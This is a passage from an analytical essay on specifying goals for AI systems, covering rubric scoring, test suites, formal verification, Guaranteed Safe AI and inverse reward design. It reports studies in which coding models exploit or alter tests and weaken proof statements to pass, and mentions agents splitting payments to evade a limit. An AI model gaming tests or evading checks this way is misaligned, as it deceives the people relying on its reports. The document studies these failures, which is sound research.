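On task quality, models agreed with people 88 percent as well as people agreed with each other, but on the other criteria they agreed only 58 and 66 percent as well. The models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, so a user who saw only the models' scores would not notice this gap. Averaging several models didn't remove it, because the models shared a view that people didn't. Some of these models, such as GPT-4, are old.

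*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes people's agreement with each other as the practical ceiling for an automatic scorer on subjective rubrics. A correlation of 0.36 between two people's scores for "acceptable language" suggests that they don't mean quite the same thing by the term, so a user who wants consistent scores first has to decide what it means.

Rewriting a rubric until models agree on how to apply it doesn't ensure that it captures what people want. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, score texts against a rubric, then had a model clarify the clauses on which the five disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the five rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. For medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement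 improved by the standards the researchers had set beforehand. Han and Kim suggest that the model rewriting an ambiguous clause may choose a reading the experts didn't have in mind. Similarly, a specification copied from faulty code is consistent with the code but not with what the user wanted.

Models sometimes misapply criteria that are not vague. One medical criterion is met only if a reply asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply had asked such questions and therefore failed, then marked the criterion as met. Rubric authors can avoid some of these mistakes by wording criteria positively, and can leave anything countable, such as a reply's length, to ordinary code. Code may not cover many criteria, though. A model assigned none of the 75 criteria in Han and Kim's rubrics to the four simple checkers available, but those checkers looked only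 for surface faults such as repetition and cut-off endings.

Han and Kim recommend using the models' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and a few human judgements to decide what those clauses should mean. The shop's owner could read the 20 replies to customers whose politeness the models disagreed about most. If half of them refuse a refund in one blunt sentence, the owner has to decide whether that is rude, and can then add the verdict to the rubric with two of the replies as examples.

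## Specifying goals to more capable AI systems

A shop owner can leave gaps in a rubric or a contract because the people who fill them usually try to be useful. Wayne relies on this when he excludes the converter that also mines cryptocurrency. Anyone who writes a partial specification assumes some good faith. The rule that the shop never ships more units than it has received doesn't require the shop to ship anything, but no programmer would read it as permission to refuse every order.

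### A hundred programs that pass

Suppose 100 programs meet the owner's specification, and the owner would be happy with 95 of them. A programmer who tries to do what the owner wants will hardly ever deliver one of the other five. Even a programmer who picked at random would do so only 5 percent of the time.

Now suppose a search tries some of the 100 programs at random and keeps the cheapest, and the five bad programs are the five cheapest. That is often roughly true, because leaving out something the owner wanted saves work. A program that refuses every order takes one line. If the search tries k programs, the chance that it keeps a bad one is

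1 − C(95, k) / C(100, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The last column of the table assumes that the owner has added conditions that rule out four of the five bad programs, but not the cheapest.

| Programs tried | Five bad programs among 100 | One bad program among 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 42% | 10% |
| 50 | 97% | 52% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The extra conditions cut the blind programmer's risk from 5 percent to 1 percent but make no difference for a search that tries everything. The same specification becomes less useful as the search becomes more powerful.

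On the partial-capture view, a specification is better the more unwanted programs it rules out. But when a search produces the program, what matters is whether the simplest program that passes is acceptable, so an author should ask what that program would do. For the stock rule, it would refuse every order. Adding the condition that the shop ships every paid order it has stock for rules out that program.

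Language models fall between the programmer and the search. They learn from code that people mostly wrote in good faith, but developers often train them further by rewarding any output that passes an automatic check. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, exploited the check at a rate of 0.04 before any extra training and 0.41 after training on examples and then on rewards. Another, Qwen3-8B, was still at 0.03 after the examples and rose to 0.17 after the rewards. The behaviour also carried over to HumanEval exercises, which were not part of the training.

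### How often models exploit tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the request. In one task, a test expects the answer 3 where the request implies 2. Models were told to follow the request over the tests, so any pass means the model went against what the user wanted, and the ideal score is zero. When one expected answer in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in large software projects, but 2.9 percent of short contest problems.

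On contest problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed up to 92 percent with loose instructions, but 1 percent when told to stop and explain any test that conflicted with the request. OpenAI's o3 still passed 33 percent with the stricter instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

Letting the model hand the task back to a person helped more there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A test suite has only two outcomes, pass and fail, so an honest "this can't be done" counts as a failure. Adding a third outcome for handing the task back is a small change to the specification, and it makes the honest response acceptable.

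Hiding the tests brought exploitation close to zero, but the models then solved fewer unaltered tasks. Models that monitored the transcripts caught 86 to 89 percent of exploits on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks.

Impossible tasks leave a model no honest way to pass, so they show what it will do under pressure and not how often it exploits ordinary work. For that, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had models review 3,810 successful attempts at normal benchmark tasks. They confirmed an exploit only if the record showed what the agent did, that it did so knowingly, and that this bore on the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, they counted the tasks on which at least one of a model's successful attempts involved an exploit:

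| Model | Tasks compared | With a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Newer models exploited these tests more often until the two latest releases, which exploited them much less. Passing fewer tasks doesn't fully explain the drop, since Fable 5 had used an exploit on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because they had not standardised the runs and most exploits depended on whether the agent could reach a finished solution. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1's exploit rate was slightly higher than Fable 5's, at 3.0 percent against 1.5.

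Opportunity therefore seems to explain at least as much as a model's general tendency. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports similar evidence. In one set-up, two of five models never exploited a series of games, and the other three often did so only after several games. Once a model had exploited a game, it was much more likely to exploit another, perhaps partly because some series were easier to exploit.

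A specification that lists forbidden actions can leave open other ways to reach the outcome it is meant to prevent. A repair to one SWE-Bench Pro task had the same weakness. It blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected information, and repeating the agent's steps no longer worked. But in a fresh run, one of seven attempts reached the same information another way. The benchmark needed to prevent agents from getting the information by any route.

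Some of the passes that Luo and colleagues rejected involved no exploit. One agent wrote all seven tests it was asked for and received full credit, even though it put them in a new file instead of the existing one that the grading rubric required. The check was too weak, as it might have been with a human programmer.

### Changing what has to be proved

A proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, but a model that is allowed to edit what it has to prove can make its task easier by weakening the statement.

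In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave open models 630 C programs, each with an assertion, and asked them to add whatever Frama-C needed to prove it. Many outputs passed verification only after the model had changed the program or the assertion. Excluding these outputs lowered success rates by about 20 percent on average. For reasoning models on the newer programs, for example, the first-attempt success rate fell from 12.4 to 10.2 percent.

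The share of changed outputs ranged from 9 to 73 percent, depending on the model and the set of programs. These figures overstate deliberate gaming because they include harmless rewrites, such as turning a variable into a named constant. Reasoning had no consistent effect. On the newer programs, it lowered the share from 73 to 18 percent for Qwen3-32B but raised it from 20 to 31 percent for GLM-4.6. Changes like these are easy to catch, because a tool can compare the program and the assertion with the originals before it accepts a proof.

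That defence needs an original to compare with. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026), three models had to make 303 C functions pass VeriFast, another verifier for C. Each function came in three versions, one with an English description of the intended behaviour, one with a formal contract and one with a fuller formal contract. The researchers compared the contracts in the 2,727 outputs with the intended behaviour and judged 87 percent equivalent, 5 percent stronger, 4 percent weaker and 3 percent changed in other ways.

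Of the 116 weakened contracts, 114 came from the English versions. About one in eight contracts was weakened when the model had to write the contract itself, compared with one in 900 when somebody had already written it formally. The first figure is rough because the English descriptions were ambiguous and reviewers often disagreed about them, but the difference is far too large for those disagreements to explain.

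This doesn't look like systematic gaming. If the models had weakened contracts to make proofs succeed, the English versions should have verified most often, but they verified least often, 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the fuller contracts. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all well behind current models. In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Generate Verifiable Specifications* (2024), GPT-4o changed the contract in 20 of 126 files and weakened it in 10 of them. The two studies count different units, so they don't show a trend.

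### Guaranteed Safe AI

Anyone who can't count on good faith needs a check that works without it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build such checks for AI systems in general, from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the safety specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

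In Jackson's terms, the world model contains the domain assumptions W, and the safety specification is a requirement R on the world. The proposal is therefore more ambitious than ordinary program verification, which usually leaves W unstated. If the verifier approves a plan, it doesn't matter whether a cooperative system or an unrestrained search produced it.

Unlike the rewards that developers use in training, a safety specification must also be something a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. A robot told to stay at least a metre from people can meet that condition and carry on working, whereas one rewarded for distance would always gain by moving further away. The easiest way to satisfy the limit is to stand still, which is useless but harmless. Limits are therefore better suited to an uncooperative implementer than descriptions of what a system should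 achieve.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, by how much safety they would give if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Rules that people write by hand for limited properties |
| 4 | Logical rules in which neural networks interpret some of the concepts |
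| 5 | Rules that AI systems write and people check part by part |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |

Engineers already work at level 3 when they prove that a robot won't collide with anything or that a controller keeps a machine within a safe range, but nobody has come close to level 7.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least

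(1 − ε)^n

If the model's error rate is one in 1,000 per step, the guarantee falls to 90 percent after 100 steps and 37 percent after 1,000. A 99.9 percent guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an error rate of at most about one in a million per step.

### Can anyone define harm?

People would naturally want to prove that an AI system never harms anyone, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people sometimes disagree about whether somebody has been harmed. For example, whether a chatbot's advice does harm depends on who follows it and what else is going on in their life, so proving that it never gives harmful advice would require an enormously detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

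Critics argue that the world model is at least as big an obstacle. Chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules, and even complete rules would help little without precise measurements of the starting state. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, when nobody yet knows what a large part of human RNA does.

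Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that world models may be inaccurate. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit.

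The reply from dangerous plans is the weakest. A dangerous system needs only one plan that works and a model accurate enough for that plan, while a guarantee needs a model that people can check and that is accurate for everything the system might do. The reply from explicit assumptions is right, but stating an assumption doesn't make it true. The A320's assumption about its struts would still have been false at Warsaw if someone had written it down.

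The uncertainty reply works best where a model doesn't have to predict anything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the limit to hold for all of them. The shop checkout model does this by letting customers order in any sequence. But the wider the set, the less a system can do while staying within the limit. For example, if the set includes pedestrians jumping in front of a car at any moment, the car is provably safe only when parked.

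### Narrow limits

The best answer to the objection about harm is to specify narrow limits instead of values. For automated medical research, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how dangerous the molecules a system proposes can be. Setting such a limit requires a reason not to exceed it, but no theory of what is good for people.

Suppose the shop lets an AI agent buy stock. The owner can't specify good purchasing, but can require approval for any payment above 500 euros. A small payment program can enforce this rule, and a verifier can prove that it does, whatever the agent tries. But the rule is only a partial specification, and the agent can still spend 2,000 euros without approval by making four payments of 500. A limit of 500 euros a day prevents this but still permits 15,000 euros of bad purchases in a month. The owner has to decide how much the shop can afford to lose, which is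 far easier than defining good purchasing.

Safeguarded AI, Britain's best-known programme set up to develop such guarantees, has also moved towards narrower targets. The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder where Dalrymple is a programme director. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), he described cancelling the selection for one of the programme's technical areas and widening the toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to include software, hardware and multi-agent systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan since May 2026 has been to expand the tools and apply them to cybersecurity.

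ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* aims to let verification keep pace with AI agents that write more software in an hour than teams used to write in months. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) says formal methods offer proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification," which is a claim about limits, not values.

ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, not to the critics' arguments. The change nevertheless moves the programme to the area where their objections are weakest, because engineers build computers to behave as their manuals describe. Dalrymple has also lowered his expectations. *World running out of time for AI safety* (Storyboard18, 2026) reports that he thinks a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and that the realistic course is to control and mitigate the damage.

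Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to produce verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. That seems right, because a verified payment program limits what the purchasing agent can spend but doesn't make it buy what the shop needs.

### A stated goal as evidence

Another approach accepts that people will write bad specifications and changes how the system reads them. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which an agent treats the goal that somebody wrote down as evidence of what that person wanted. They assume that designers choose goals that would lead to good results in the settings they have in mind. For a stated goal s and a possible true goal w, the agent then reasons by Bayes' rule:

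P(w | s) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V)

Here V is how good the result would be, judged by w, if an agent pursued s in the designer's own setting, and β represents how carefully designers choose. If β is zero, the stated goal carries no information, and if β is very large, the agent assumes the designer chose almost perfectly for that setting.

Inverse Reward Design gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never mentions lava, because there was none on the map used for testing. A robot that follows the stated goal literally gives lava no penalty and drives across it. Another robot might treat the goal as evidence of what the designer wants. No route on the test map crosses lava, so the value of each route is the same whether lava is harmless or disastrous, and the stated goal leaves this robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.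 Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that crossing lava loses 100 points. Crossing then has an expected loss of 10 points, so a detour that loses 4 is worth taking.

This expresses mathematically part of what a good-faith programmer does, which is to notice when a specification leaves something out and not treat the omission as permission. By the same reasoning, a system would infer that an owner who bothers to limit what the shop ships presumably wants it to ship something.

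Inverse reward design requires the true goal to be among the goals that the agent considers. An agent that avoids everything its designer never mentioned will be of little use in an unfamiliar place, where almost everything is new. The researchers tested the method in small simulated worlds, which are very different from the tasks that people now give language models. Most importantly, the agent has to pursue the goal it infers and not the one it was given. The method can help a cooperative system cooperate better, but a system that training has led to pursue whatever passes the check will not apply the method to itself.

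### Goals in ordinary language

Developers of current language models mostly rely on long documents in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out which instructions take priority when the company, a developer and a user want different things, identifies rules that nobody may override, and illustrates difficult cases with sample replies. Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it asks for and leaves the rest to the model's judgement. This resembles the shop's returns policy, except that the model also decides the doubtful cases.

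Such documents can mention harm, honesty and respect without defining them. But nobody can prove that a model follows such a document, and the documents contain ambiguities and conflicts. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for these problems by giving twelve models from several companies requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. OpenAI's models violated the Model Spec far more often on requests that divided the twelve models, and the models used to judge compliance often disagreed about what the document required.

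TiCoder also looks for disagreement, but it can ask the user, who knows what the list is for. When a model's guidelines call for both honesty and kindness, and a request allows only one, the answer may not exist yet, in which case someone at the company has to decide.

A clear document doesn't determine how a model behaves under pressure either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to have a character based on written rules or on values. The researchers then trained these models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. The character training did not prevent the models from exploiting tests afterwards, including the impossible ones from ImpossibleBench. By contrast, the stop-and-explain instruction in ImpossibleBench had a very large effect on GPT-5. Both results make sense if ordinary-language instructions work well on a model that training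 has made inclined to follow them, and badly on one that training has rewarded for exploiting tests. A larger model might keep its character better, so a result from a model with 20 billion parameters is weak evidence.

### If intent formalization succeeds for software

If models learn to write and update contracts faithfully while asking the user only a few questions, some of that ability would help directly with more capable AI systems.

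Limits on what agents can do would become much easier to get right. Payment programs, permission checks and the software that isolates an agent from the rest of a network are ordinary programs, and their requirements are mostly short. A model that writes contracts for these programs could ask the owner whether four payments of 500 euros should count as one payment, before the purchasing agent discovers that they are counted separately.

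A proof would also remain useful against a system that behaves differently when it notices a test, because a proof about the payment program holds whether or not the agent knows it is being watched. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such behavior is hard to rule out with evaluations, and that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release despite months of testing.

Much of what makes intent formalization work in software would be missing, though. Users can check a software contract by running it and looking at what it permits, but nobody can list the outcomes that "improve the hospital's staffing" permits, let alone judge each in a second. A simulation could produce some of them, but it would depend on a model of how nurses and patients behave, which brings back the problem of domain assumptions.

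Software mistakes are also usually reversible. If the shop's search ranks a lamp badly, the owner changes the rule, and customers have lost only a few seconds. Suppose a specification leads to an unacceptable result in 5 percent of decisions. Over 20 reversible decisions, the owner has to correct about one. If the decisions are irreversible and a single bad one is a disaster, the chance of getting through all 20 without a disaster is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. A method that relies on learning from mistakes can therefore be dangerous for irreversible decisions even if it works very well for reversible ones.

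A program also runs in a bounded setting. A sorting function receives a list, and its contract describes every list it can receive. Jackson's small-scope hypothesis, that small cases expose most faults, relies on similar bounds. An agent with internet access can encounter anything online, including other people's attempts to mislead it, and its actions can change what it receives next. If models learn to write good formal specifications for software, that would therefore be good evidence that they can formalize the limits on an agent's tools, but weak evidence that they can formalize an open-ended goal.

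### If it fails

We would learn more from failure, because software is the favourable case. If models and users together can't reliably turn "remove duplicates" or a discount policy into the right contract, even with tests they can run and time to correct mistakes, they won't manage it for goals without those advantages. We would then lose most of the hope for safety specifications at levels 5 to 7, which need either AI systems that write faithful rules or people who can write comprehensive ones. We would also lose part of ARIA's hope that verification can keep pace with AI-written software, because proofs would be produced faster than anyone could tell whether they proved the right thing.

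Several approaches don't depend on a complete specification of what the user wants. Proving that a program never corrupts its memory requires almost no knowledge of the user's goals. Experts can go on writing specifications for a few critical components, as they did for the seL4 microkernel, and a spending limit can be stated in one sentence. Inverse reward design already assumes that stated goals are flawed, so more evidence of flaws doesn't count against it. An agent that hands a task back when the request and the tests conflict needs only permission to stop, rather than a better specification.

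The remedy depends on why the programme fails. If models write contracts badly only because they were trained on little Verus and Dafny code, more training may fix the problem, as newer models' results on textbook mathematics suggest. If users can't say what they want even when a system asks them good questions, the problem would affect the Model Spec and the constitution as much as any contract, and neither a different notation nor a better verifier would help. The remaining option would be to keep the decisions given to AI systems small enough to reverse, so that people can still find out what they wanted by seeing the results.
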